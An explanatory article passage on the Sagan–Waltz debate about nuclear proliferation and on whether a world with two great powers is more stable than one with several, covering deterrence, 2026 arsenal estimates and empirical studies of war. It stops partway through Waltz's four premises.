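# Bipolarity, the spread of nuclear weapons and the Sagan–Waltz debate

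## Nuclear powers, great powers and what stability means

The Sagan–Waltz debate is a long-running argument in international relations about what happens when more states get nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American theorist in the field, held that the slow spread of these weapons makes war less likely, because states act with great care when they might suffer nuclear retaliation. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, answered that more nuclear states mean more danger, because the military organizations that handle the weapons make mistakes and pursue their own interests. Waltz was also the best-known defender of an older claim, that a world with two great powers is more peaceful than a world with several. People often confuse Waltz's two claims because both concern how the number of nuclear powers or great powers affects peace, but a reader can accept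 either without the other.

### Deterrence and second-strike capability

Deterring an adversary means keeping it from acting by threatening punishment that outweighs its gain. According to a lecture by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the word "deterrence" comes from criminal law, where lawyers used it to describe punishments meant to frighten other would-be offenders.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) distinguished deterrence from defence, two terms that everyday speech mixes up. A defence dissuades an attacker by making the attack look too hard to carry out. A deterrent force can dissuade an attacker even if it leaves the country wide open to attack, because the attacker expects to suffer terribly afterwards. Waltz's example of pure defence is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications of the 1930s, which offered no means of punishing an attacker. He also distinguished coercion,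 in which a state uses a threat to make another state do something rather than refrain from it.

A threat of punishment works only if the means of punishing survive the attack. Suppose two hostile states each keep ten nuclear missiles at known sites, and each could destroy all ten of the other's in one surprise attack. Both governments know this, and each knows that the other knows it, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first even if neither wants a war. Now suppose each moves a few of its missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find. Firing first would no longer disarm the enemy, so neither state has that reason to fire early. Each now has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

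Waltz thought that a few surviving weapons would be enough to deter an attack. He argued that once a government is asking whether it would lose two cities or ten, errors in the estimate hardly matter. But Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, suggests that a newly arming state would stay exposed to attempts to stop it until it had a survivable arsenal of perhaps a hundred weapons or more.

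Two sorts of attack threaten a state in that exposed position. A preventive war is an attack on a weaker rival before it grows stronger, for instance before it has a bomb. A pre-emptive strike is meant to blunt an enemy attack believed to be imminent. Israel acted preventively when it bombed a suspected Syrian reactor at Al Kibar in 2007, because Syria had no bomb and so could not have been about to launch a nuclear attack. Preventive attack is most tempting while a state is building its first weapons, and becomes less so as the arsenal gets harder to destroy. The temptation to pre-empt arises between states that are both already armed, and it can return in any crisis as long as their forces remain vulnerable.

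Nuclear-armed states also practise extended deterrence, which means promising to protect an ally with their own weapons. Chevreuil (2026) describes how the United States has offered this protection for decades in exchange for allies' commitments to stay non-nuclear. The promise is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on oneself, because the protector puts its own cities at risk for someone else's. Waltz attributed France's decision to build a bomb, and Britain's decision to keep its own, largely to doubts that such a promise would be kept.

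All of this assumes a decision-maker who weighs costs and acts on the result. Rational deterrence theory holds that states weigh costs well enough for the prospect of nuclear retaliation to restrain them, and Waltz is its leading proponent in the debate over the spread of nuclear weapons. Sagan relies on organization theory, which studies how routines, limited information and internal interests shape what large organizations do. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of Sagan and Waltz's joint book, quotes Sagan as saying that the weapons are actually controlled by "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations".

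### Two counts

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system, with two in a bipolar system and three or more in a multipolar one. It is separate from the number of nuclear-armed states. In 1981, Waltz called the world bipolar in the same paper in which he counted seven members of the nuclear club: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India and Israel.

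Waltz thought the world could stay bipolar as nuclear weapons spread, because in his view a bomb does not make a state a great power. A great power combines economic, military, political and geographic assets on a scale that others cannot reach. Waltz pointed to military budgets: in 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's spending, and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's. He also argued that the middling nuclear states could not become a third pole by banding together. A decision to fire might be suicidal for all of them, so none would leave it to a committee, and separate national forces do not add up to one large one. He did not think wealth alone was enough either, and did not count Japan as a great power even though its output was then approaching the Soviet Union's.

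The gap between the number of nuclear powers and the number of great powers has widened since then. North Korea has nuclear weapons but is not considered a great power. Scholars disagree about how many great powers there are now, and the answer depends partly on what they measure. The United States and Russia have the most warheads, while the United States and China have the largest economies.

People who favour more great powers do not necessarily favour more nuclear powers. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) welcomed a move from two great powers towards several. They hoped it would give mankind more time, provided that someone could slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons. Waltz preferred two great powers to several, but was content to see more nuclear-armed states.

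The effects of bipolarity and nuclear weapons are hard to separate in the history after 1945, because the two arrived within a few years of each other. Waltz credited both with the long peace. Anyone who cites the Cold War as evidence that one of them kept the peace has to explain why the other was not the cause.

### Who has the weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's (2026) estimates of each arsenal as of January 2026, from *World nuclear forces* in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The military stockpile consists of warheads that a state could use. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

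| State | First nuclear test | Military stockpile | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | no acknowledged test | 90 | 90 |
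| All nine | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

About 4,012 of these warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the United States and Russia own some 83 per cent of the usable stockpile. The total number of warheads fell slightly during 2025 only because those two states kept dismantling old ones, while the usable stockpile grew by about 130. All the figures are estimates, and they have become harder to check since the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Israel and North Korea each have fewer than the hundred weapons that Dalton had in mind.

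A test date is a poor guide to when a state became able to use a bomb. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful and had no deliverable weapon for more than a decade afterwards. Pakistan, by contrast, could probably have assembled a weapon years before it tested one. It worked on the bomb through the 1980s, and Dalton recounts that the United States overlooked this because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, but historians usually date its first ones to about the time of the 1967 war. A comparison of a state's conduct before and after it got the bomb can therefore change with the date chosen.

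Four states have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and admitted to them in 1993. It is the only state to have made its own bombs and then disposed of them all. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were left with Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the last of those warheads had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. Moscow kept control of the launch codes throughout, so it is doubtful whether the three ever had a useful deterrent.

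Waltz expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly, and so far they have. Seven states acquired them in the first 35 years of the nuclear age, and the total has risen by two in the 45 years since he wrote.

### Counting pairs

Deterrence usually involves a pair of states, called a dyad in the statistical literature. Each of *n* states can be paired with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying these two numbers counts every pair twice, so *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

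Two states form one pair, three form three, and nine form 36. Waltz's seven formed 21. Each new nuclear-armed state forms a pair with every existing one, so a tenth would add nine pairs, for a total of 45. Eighteen states, the highest number that Waltz imagined for "someday", would form 153.

The formula counts every pair of nuclear states, and most of the 36 pairs, such as Britain and France or France and Israel, are harmless. Much more is at stake between India and Pakistan. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of possible two-sided nuclear confrontations. It leaves out those that involve three states, such as when a protector is drawn into its ally's quarrel.

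### What each side means by stability

Writers on both sides use "stability" to mean different things, commonly peace among the great powers, the absence of any nuclear use, or the survival of the system itself.

Waltz mostly has the first in mind. In 1981 he defined peace as the absence of general war among the major states. By that measure the years since 1945 were a success, even though the wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions. He applied the definition even to nuclear use in a civil war. He allowed that one side might fire a nuclear warhead at the other's stronghold, but called the result a national tragedy, not an international one. He reasoned that of all imaginable uses of nuclear weapons, this was the least likely to upset the balance between the superpowers.

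Sagan wants to prevent exactly such an event. He is concerned with the failure of deterrence and with nuclear war, whether deliberate or accidental, so in his view a single unauthorized launch counts against the spread of nuclear weapons even if no great power goes to war over it. Sagan and Waltz could in principle both be right, since more nuclear-armed states might bring fewer wars and also a higher chance that somebody sets off a nuclear weapon. Choosing between those outcomes requires a judgment about how many conventional wars would be as bad as one nuclear explosion, and neither theory includes one.

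The survival of the system is the older concern, and it matters mainly in the argument about great powers. Deutsch and Singer defined stability as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation comes to dominate, that most members survive and that no large-scale war occurs. Waltz, too, pointed out that the bipolar system had lasted more than three decades. Ten years later it was gone, but the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991 without a general war or any use of nuclear weapons. The Cold War order therefore met two of the three tests of stability but not the test of survival.

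Some recent events fit none of the three neatly. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. No great powers fought each other, nobody used a nuclear weapon, and the international system carried on as before. Yet SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) quotes the institute's director, Karim Haggag, who counts this conflict among the events that challenge the logic of nuclear deterrence. Haggag is applying a stricter standard, that nuclear-armed rivals should not fight at all.

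### The debate from 1961 to 2026

The argument about great powers came first. In 1961 the political scientist Roger Masters described a model of a world with several blocs. In 1964 Deutsch and Singer published their case for multipolarity, and Waltz defended the opposite view in "The Stability of a Bipolar World". France had tested a bomb in 1960, and China tested its first in October 1964, some months after both essays appeared. The two countries' tests led officials in Washington to debate whether to let selected friendly countries acquire nuclear weapons. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, rejected the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 1965. He doubted that anyone could control the spread so selectively, or that the United States could stay out of a conflict serious enough for nuclear weapons to matter. American policy came to reflect his view, and the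 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five member states give up the right to nuclear weapons, entered into force in 1970.

Waltz's 1981 paper, subtitled "More May Be Better", reopened the question. Sagan's reply, that more will be worse, reached a wide readership in 1995, when the two put their cases side by side in a short book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the second edition, in 2003, covered their rivalry along with terrorism and missile defence. The third edition, in 2012, added Iraq, North Korea, Iran and the question of abolishing nuclear weapons. That same year Waltz, who died in 2013, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that an Iranian bomb might make the Middle East somewhat safer. The Israeli prime minister denounced this argument at the United Nations, according to The National Interest's *A TNI Classic*.

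The latest debate is about selective spread, in which only chosen states, usually allies, acquire nuclear weapons. Its supporters also call it friendly proliferation. In a *Foreign Affairs* article published on 19 November 2025, Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond of the University of Oklahoma argued that Germany, Japan and Canada should acquire nuclear weapons. Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) called the arguments unsound and warned that America's rivals would respond in kind. In March 2026 Dalton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, attacked the whole idea, starting from Foster's 1965 essay. He lists six friendly states where people now discuss the bomb in public: Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine.

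## Whether two great powers are safer than several

Waltz's argument about great powers does not depend on nuclear weapons. He set it out in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964), reworked it in his main theoretical book, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and used it again in the 1981 paper. He restated it in "The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory" (1988), but conceded that it could hardly explain the peace since 1945 on its own.

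### Waltz's argument for two

Waltz started from anarchy, which in international relations means only that no authority above states keeps order among them. Each state must protect itself, and the steps it takes tend to frighten its neighbours, who arm in turn. Waltz thought this explained why war keeps recurring, though not why any particular war broke out. He asked how the frequency of war changes with the number of great powers.

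When there are five great powers, none can match every coalition that might form against it, so each needs allies. Those allies usually have little in common beyond fear of another state. Any of them can defect, and each wants a say in strategy in return for staying. When there are only two great powers, neither has a potential ally big enough to decide the outcome, so each builds up its own forces. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz called this internal balancing, as opposed to external balancing through alliances. He thought it more dependable because a government has more control over its own army and factories than over its allies.

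Waltz's main example of alliances going wrong is 1914. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia, and the partners in each alliance were nearly equal. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, because the collapse of the Austro-Hungarian Empire would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. If France marched, Russia had to follow, because a German victory over France would have been a defeat for Russia too. Each country could drag its partner into a war but could not hold it back. Waltz contrasted this with 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and presented Washington with a fait accompli. The United States opposed its two main allies and put heavy financial pressure on one of them. It could do so because its security depended on them far less than theirs depended on it.

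Relative strength is also easier to judge when there are only two powers. Suppose two great powers quarrel in a world of five. Each of the other three can join either side or stay out, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible line-ups. A government planning for war has to guess which one it will face. With only two powers, there is one line-up. Waltz still gave this reason in 2000 in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, where he argued that uncertainty about strength multiplies as the number of powers grows and that the cohesion of a coalition is hard to estimate.

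The last part of the argument concerns who must respond to a threat. When there are several great powers, each can hope that another will deal with an aggressor. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could describe the Czechoslovak crisis as a quarrel among people the British knew nothing about. Waltz remarked that President Truman could hardly have said the same of Korea in 1950, because nobody else would resist the Soviet Union's ally if the United States did not. He thought that Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and later Hitler had both hoped that a united opposition would not form against them, a hope that neither side can have when there are only two great powers.

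The two world wars illustrate opposite failures. In 1914 states followed their allies into war too readily, and in the 1930s they waited too long for each other to stop Germany. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, who named these patterns chain-ganging and buck-passing in 1990, objected that nobody can predict which will occur from the number of great powers alone. They argued that states chain themselves together when leaders believe attack is easier than defence, and pass the buck when leaders believe the reverse. Both failures require several great powers, so this does not refute Waltz, but it does mean that his theory predicts only that something will go wrong, not which failure it will be.

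Waltz accepted that a world of two great powers has its own danger, which is overreaction. Each power treats any loss as the other's gain and answers every move, so crises come often. The Truman Doctrine followed communist guerrilla activity in Greece, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin followed a plan to create a West German government. In Waltz's view, a crisis shows that someone is resisting a change, and people should worry when interests conflict and no crises occur. He thought miscalculation was worse than overreaction because it can lead to war between the great powers, while overreaction at worst wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. That ranking depends on his narrow definition of peace, and someone who counts the dead of limited wars may reverse it.

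Waltz also argued that very large states find most of what they need at home, so two of them trade little with each other and have less to quarrel about. That was true of the United States and the Soviet Union but is not true of the United States and China, so this argument would not apply to a new bipolar world built around them. In 1964 he had also argued that two very strong powers have enough strength in reserve to absorb shocks. China joined the Soviet side in 1949 and broke with it about a decade later, and neither move upset the balance between Moscow and Washington. If so large a state had changed sides in 1910, it might well have upset the balance of power at that time.

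### Mearsheimer's forecast for Europe

In the summer of 1990, as the Cold War was ending, John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago applied this reasoning to Europe's future. In *Back to the Future* (Mearsheimer 1990), he asked what would happen if Soviet, American and British forces left the middle of the continent and both NATO and the Warsaw Pact dissolved. He expected a Europe of about five major powers: Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy. He thought it would probably be less violent than the Europe of 1900 to 1945, but substantially more prone to violence than the Europe of the Cold War. He noted that some 50 million Europeans were killed in the two world wars, compared with probably no more than 15,000 in the two European conflicts after 1945, in Hungary and Cyprus.

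He gave three reasons for preferring two powers, and the simplest is that fewer pairs of states could fight. Two great powers form only one pair, and their smaller allies are unlikely to fight each other because each great power demands allegiance and controls its own side. With several great powers, wars can break out between any two of them, between a great power and a small one, or between two small ones that nobody controls.

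Mearsheimer's second reason is that imbalances of strength are more common among several powers. Two powers can gang up on a third, or a strong one can bully a weak one that has no protector. In principle the remaining powers should unite against the aggressor, but he listed several obstacles. Geography may keep them from applying pressure in time. Each would prefer that others bear the burden. A state with two enemies may let them exhaust each other, and a state that does not expect to be the next victim may do nothing. Even willing partners need time to agree, and an aggressor can strike first. In a world of exactly three powers, a state attacked by the other two has no potential great-power ally. Motin compared three ancient and medieval systems of three powers and concluded that they were more prone to devastating wars than systems with two or with many.

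His third reason is miscalculation, and here he added to Waltz's point about counting coalitions. Two lasting rivals learn what the other will fight for and settle into what he called rules of the road. When coalitions shift, those understandings no longer apply. A state may have barely learned its limits with one adversary when that adversary becomes a friend and a former friend becomes the new adversary. It can then push too far without meaning to.

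Mearsheimer also distinguished the number of great powers from how equal they are. He thought peace was more likely when the strongest state had no large advantage over the second-strongest, however many great powers there were. Two powers tend towards equality because the weaker one has no major ally and must close the gap itself. The second-strongest of five may find it easier to form an alliance and leave the gap as it is.

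The decades since 1990 are not a fair test of this forecast, though people sometimes cite them as one. The wars in the former Yugoslavia and Russia's invasion of Ukraine seem to support it, while the peace among Germany, France, Britain and Italy seems to contradict it. But the forecast's conditions were only half met, since the Warsaw Pact dissolved but NATO did not, and American troops stayed. The western European powers never had to manage their security without the United States, so nobody has seen how they would behave in the world he described.

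### Deutsch and Singer's argument for several

Deutsch and Singer thought that the division into two sides that Waltz favored was itself the danger. If there are only two camps, every dispute sets members of one against members of the other, whether over trade, a border or a canal. Each new quarrel deepens the old ones, and each side comes to see the other simply as the enemy. When there are several powers, a state's opponent on one issue is often its partner on another. Political scientists call such links cross-cutting ties. They give governments a reason to moderate their quarrels, because they expect to need each other later.

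A world of several powers also has more room for third parties that can help settle disputes. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) describes how they can help. They can provide a neutral meeting place, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968. They can propose terms that neither side would accept from the other. Occasionally they can decide the dispute themselves, if both sides have agreed to arbitration. When nearly every state belongs to one of two camps, few are left to do this.

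Cross-cutting ties can help governments calm a dispute, but they can also help spread it. A state that is losing on one issue may stir up another to split its opponents. Wayman gave the example of the Soviet Union, which found little interest in communism in the Arab world but won friends there by supplying arms for use against Israel.

Deutsch and Singer's other mechanism is the limited attention of leaders, diplomats and intelligence services. If each of *n* great powers divides its attention evenly among the others, it gives each one a share of 1/(*n* − 1).

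| Great powers | Pairs | Share of attention for each other power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 10 | 45 | 11% |

The share of attention a power can give each rival falls quickly at first as the number of powers grows, then slowly. Going from two powers to three halves it, while going from nine to ten barely changes it. Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a state must give another "some minimum percentage" of its external attention before it can move towards armed conflict with it. If that minimum were 20 per cent, say, a power in a system of two, three or five could give any one rival enough attention to fight it, but a power in a system of ten could not unless it neglected another rival. If the minimum were 30 per cent, a power in a system of five could not do so either. The effect therefore depends on where the threshold lies, which nobody has measured.

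It is also doubtful that states divide their attention evenly, since they watch the neighbours that frighten them. There were eight great powers before 1914, so an even division would have given each state's seven rivals about 14 per cent of its attention apiece, yet Britain and Germany concentrated on each other enough to run a naval race.

Deutsch and Singer's argument about arms races has a more technical problem. They built on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who modelled arms races with a pair of equations. In the simplest case, with two equal rivals, each state adds arms at a rate of *k* times what its rival has, and sheds them at a rate of *a* times what it has itself, because arms are a burden. If *k* is larger than *a*, the arms race escalates without limit. If there are *n* states instead, each divides the same attention among its *n* − 1 rivals and reacts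 to each of them at a rate of only *k*/(*n* − 1), so any one pair, taken alone, looks more stable. But if all the rivals are arming, the reactions add up to *k* again, and the race as a whole escalates without limit under the same condition as before.

Dividing a state's attention among several powers therefore slows an arms race only if some of those powers are not enemies. If two of a state's four counterparts are friendly, it reacts only half as strongly, so the attention argument needs the argument about cross-cutting ties to explain why arms races would slow. It can stand alone for the decision to go to war, because wars usually start between particular states, and a government with four rivals may hesitate to commit itself against one.

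Waltz agreed that having more great powers divides leaders' attention, but he concluded that divided attention leads to mistakes. Both sides agree that more powers mean more uncertainty, but Deutsch and Singer expect uncertain leaders to be careful, while Waltz expects them to be careless or too hopeful. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, pointed out in the late 1970s that each theory assumes all leaders respond to uncertainty in the same way. A leader who dislikes risk will hold back when the odds are unclear, but one who enjoys it will not. If he is right, the number of great powers has no constant effect on war, because the effect depends on how willing the leaders in office are to take risks.

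Deutsch and Singer argued that tight bipolarity looks substantially worse at keeping the peace than a system of several powers, in both the short run and the long run. But in their model, even a balance-of-power system with many members eventually destroys itself.

### A mixed system, and the danger of decline

Richard Rosecrance thought each camp was partly right. In "Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and the Future" (1966), he agreed with Waltz that two dominant powers can keep order among the rest, and with Deutsch and Singer that other substantial powers can ease the rivalry between those two. He expected more conflicts in a fully multipolar world than in a bipolar one, though perhaps less serious ones, because less would be at stake in each. He recommended a mixture he called bi-multipolarity, in which the two strongest states would restrain wars elsewhere and the second-rank powers would mediate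 between them and serve as buffers.

Rosecrance's mixture is attractive, but it requires second-rank powers strong enough for the two leaders to listen to them. If those powers become so strong that either leader depends on them, the troubles of 1914 return. It also requires the two leaders to cooperate in restraining others while remaining rivals. They did so over Suez in 1956, when Washington and Moscow both wanted the fighting to stop, but they backed opposite sides in Korea and Vietnam.

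Dale Copeland raised a deeper objection to Waltz in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). In his theory, the state that starts a major war is typically strong but expects to decline steeply, so its leaders choose preventive war while they can still win. The number of great powers matters because it determines how strong a declining state must be before it dares to attack.

Copeland argued that two powers are more dangerous than several, because a declining state has more reason to fight when it has only one rival. Suppose a declining state has 40 units of strength and its four rivals have 15 each. It could easily beat any one of them, but together they have 60. Even if they do not unite, a long war against one would leave it weak beside the other three, so it has good reason to accept its decline. If there are only two powers, with 50 units each, the declining one has a fair chance of winning,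 and no third power can profit if the war weakens it. On this view, the simple calculation Waltz described makes war more likely. Copeland pointed to Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century, three cases he classed as bipolar that ended in major war.

Defenders of Waltz could reply, as one option, that two powers tend towards equality, as Mearsheimer argued. That does not help much, because in Copeland's theory near-equality is enough for a declining state to attack.

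A better reply is that the ancient cases were not bipolar. Wayman treated the Peloponnesian War as an example of multipolar behaviour. Athens needed the navy of its friend Corcyra, and Sparta needed the wealth of its ally Corinth, so when those two smaller cities quarrelled neither leader could stand aside, much as in 1914. By Waltz's standard, Athens and Sparta were not self-reliant enough to count as two poles. Yet Mearsheimer, who was on Waltz's side, listed them among the apparent examples of warlike bipolar systems. The reply also risks circularity. If scholars reclassify a system as multipolar whenever allies drag its two dominant states into war, no such war can count as evidence against the claim that bipolarity is safer.

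The strongest evidence against Copeland's prediction is the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union was one of two great powers, its leaders knew in the 1980s that it was falling behind, and it had only one rival to beat. Yet it gave up eastern Europe without a fight. The most likely reason it did not attack is that the United States could have destroyed it in return. If so, nuclear weapons kept the peace, and the case does not weaken Copeland's point about bipolarity for two powers that lack them.

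### What studies of past wars found

Mearsheimer wrote in 1990 that no empirical study had provided conclusive evidence on the question and that his case rested mainly on deduction. Political scientists had by then been trying to answer the question for two decades by counting wars, mostly with data from the Correlates of War project, which lists wars and measures of national strength since 1816.

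Their results conflicted partly because they meant different things by bipolarity. Wayman separated two of these meanings. In one, two states are far stronger than the rest. In the other, states have gathered into two hostile camps. Europe has had every combination of the two. In the 1920s it had several strong powers and loose alignments. During the Second World War it still had several strong powers, but nearly all had joined one of two camps. In the early 1950s there were two dominant powers and two tight camps, and by the early 1970s the same powers were dominant but the camps had loosened. Wayman found almost no correlation between the two measures from 1815 to 1965 (0.01, where 1 is a perfect match).

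The distinction between strength and alignment resolves some of the disagreement. Waltz's argument is mainly about strength, while Deutsch and Singer's argument about cross-cutting ties is about alignment. Both could be right, in which case the safest world would have two dominant powers and loose camps, which is close to what Rosecrance wanted.

To test this, Wayman measured the capabilities of the great powers about every five years from 1815 to 1965, when there were between four and eight of them. He called the system bipolar in strength if the top two held more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities. He then measured the size of the wars in the following five years in nation-months, the sum of the months each state spent fighting.

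Wars were not more common when strength was spread among several powers. Those multipolar years made up 34 per cent of the period and saw 27 per cent of the wars between states that involved great powers, a difference small enough to be chance. But three-quarters of the wars in those years were large, including both world wars, whereas three-quarters of the wars in the bipolar years were small. This supports Waltz's argument about the size of wars but not about their frequency.

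Wayman's result supports Waltz less than it seems to. By this measure the world was bipolar for two-thirds of the period from 1815 to 1965, but Waltz and Mearsheimer both held that it was multipolar until 1945. Two leading powers with slightly more than half the strength of a group of five are very different from the United States and the Soviet Union in 1955, so Wayman tested how concentrated power was, which is not quite what Waltz was arguing about. The result is also somewhat weaker with a different cutoff between large and small wars, or between bipolar and multipolar years.

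The relationship between alignment and war was opposite in the two centuries. In the twentieth, a loosening of the camps tended to come before a period with less war (a correlation of −0.56 between the two changes), as Deutsch and Singer would expect. In the nineteenth, loosening tended to come before more war. Wayman suggested that nineteenth-century governments that saw a war coming may have left alliances to keep their options open. If so, the approach of war caused the loosening, and the nineteenth-century correlation is weak evidence of how alignment affected war.

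Bueno de Mesquita had reached a different result for the twentieth century, finding that the amount of war rose with the number of separate groupings. War correlated at 0.32 with the number of pairs of groupings and at 0.52 with the change in that number over five years. The disagreement comes largely from what the two men counted. Bueno de Mesquita included all states, not only the great powers. Wayman noted that in the 1960 data Finland and Mongolia formed a grouping of their own, which raised the number of groupings from ten to eleven and the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have done. Wayman's count gave the 1950s the tightest camps since the Napoleonic Wars, while Bueno de Mesquita's placed that decade among the four most multipolar.

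An earlier study by Michael Haas concluded that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars, nearly the reverse of what Wayman found. Wayman thought Haas had classified whole historical systems by impression, without saying whether he was judging strength or alignment.

Ted Hopf (1991) looked at Europe from 1495 to 1559, when several great powers gave way to two, the Habsburg and Ottoman empires. He found that the amount of war changed little, and argued that it depended more on whether military technology and strategy favoured attack or defence. Scholars disagree about which states to count, however. Copeland also saw two great powers for much of this period, but took the second to be France. Edward Mansfield, working with nineteenth- and twentieth-century data in the early 1990s, argued that the number of poles is too crude a measure, because two systems with the same number can differ greatly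 in how unequal their members are. He found that wars among the major powers were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and rarer when it was either very concentrated or very evenly spread. If he is right, there can be no simple rule that fewer powers are better or worse.

These studies are all limited by the rarity of great-power wars, two of which were far larger than the rest. Better measurement will not remove this limit. Any definition that counts 1914 and 1939 as multipolar will make multipolar wars look terrible, but that result comes close to restating that both world wars began in a Europe of several great powers.

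### One case with two causes

The Cold War does not settle whether two great powers are safer than several. Everyone agrees that it was bipolar, and no great-power war broke out in Europe while it lasted. But it was also nuclear almost from the start, so the effect of bipolarity is hard to separate from the effect of nuclear weapons.

| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
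| Several great powers | Europe from the start of its state system to 1945 | The present, perhaps |
| Two great powers | A few ancient and early modern cases, all disputed | The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1991 |

People usually compare the top-left box of the table with the bottom-right. Between those two boxes, the number of great powers fell, nuclear weapons arrived, and great-power war stopped. The record shows roughly the combined effect of the two changes. We cannot tell from it what either did alone, just as a patient who starts two medicines on the same day and recovers cannot tell which one worked. It is even possible that neither change would have prevented war without the other. Separating their effects would require a good case from one of the other two boxes, such as two great powers with modern armies and no nuclear weapons, but there has never been one.

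Other things changed in 1945 as well. Mearsheimer attributed the long peace mainly to the presence of only two great powers, the rough equality between them, and their large nuclear arsenals, but he said that nobody could state the relative importance of these causes precisely. He also gave some credit to the decline of extreme nationalism. Because the long peace is a single case, each additional cause makes it harder to separate their effects.

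Changes within the Cold War don't clearly separate the effects of nuclear weapons from those of bipolarity. The number of great powers stayed the same throughout, while the arsenals grew and became harder to destroy. Mearsheimer observed that a handful of major crises occurred between 1945 and 1963 and that Europe had no East–West crisis after that. The changes in the arsenals seem to explain this, but Mearsheimer's theory of bipolarity predicts the same thing, because two rivals are supposed to learn the rules of the road over time. By 1963 the two powers had the crises over Berlin and Cuba to learn from.

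In 1988 Waltz leaned towards crediting nuclear weapons, more than bipolarity, for the absence of war between the superpowers. He wrote that the two sides distrusted each other so deeply that one could easily believe some Cold War crisis would have led to war in earlier times. For a fuller explanation of why none did, he turned to nuclear weapons, which he called "that other great force for peace". He added that the probability of major war among states with nuclear weapons approaches zero. If so, bipolarity can reduce the risk very little further, and a world of five nuclear-armed great powers should be nearly as safe from great-power war as a world of two.

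The years since 1991 offer only weak evidence on this question. If peace had depended on bipolarity, we would expect a great-power war by now, and there has been none. But most scholars called the 1990s unipolar, because the United States was far ahead of every other country, so that decade did not test whether peace lasts among several great powers. In 2025 the Munich Security Conference judged it unclear whether the world was truly multipolar yet. The top right-hand box of the table therefore covers a few years at most. Those years are consistent with Waltz's belief that nuclear weapons keep the great powers at peace, but they are equally consistent with luck over a short period.

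## Waltz's case that the slow spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely

Waltz argued in 1981 that if nuclear weapons kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting, they would do the same for smaller rivals. He found it odd that people who thought the weapons had made their existing owners careful expected them to make new owners reckless. To predict the effect of their spread, he asked how they change the options of any state that has them. He reasoned that their spread makes war more likely if they make conquest and blackmail easier, and less likely if they make it easier for states to protect themselves.

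### The four premises

Waltz's first premise is that any ruler can see how destructive a nuclear war would be. Governments have often started conventional wars on hopeful guesses. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 with vague aims, expecting an easy victory. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping that Germany would beat the Soviet Union and that the Americans would tire after a year or two. Leaders can hold such hopes when defeat looks distant and its damage limited, but any leader knows what a nuclear bomb would do to the capital. Waltz therefore assumed only that rulers dread catastrophe, not that they are especially rational, and he concluded that deterrence would work in much the same way whoever was in power.

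He also held that a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if its victim does nothing and loses *L* if the victim retaliates, which happens with probability *p*. The attacker can expect a net gain only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be 99 times the gain, even a 2 per cent chance of retaliation gives the attacker an expected loss. Waltz did not do this calculation, and he approved of writers who thought that trying to calculate the losses in a nuclear war missed the point. But he reasoned similarly about China, which in 1979 had perhaps 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers. One analyst thought the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually all" was not good enough, because the few that were left might destroy Soviet cities.

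Waltz concluded from this premise that small nuclear forces suffice. He also concluded that nuclear arms races are pointless, because a state that can already inflict unacceptable damage gains nothing from matching its rival's next hundred warheads. He thought Pakistan could avoid a ruinous conventional arms race with India by getting the bomb.

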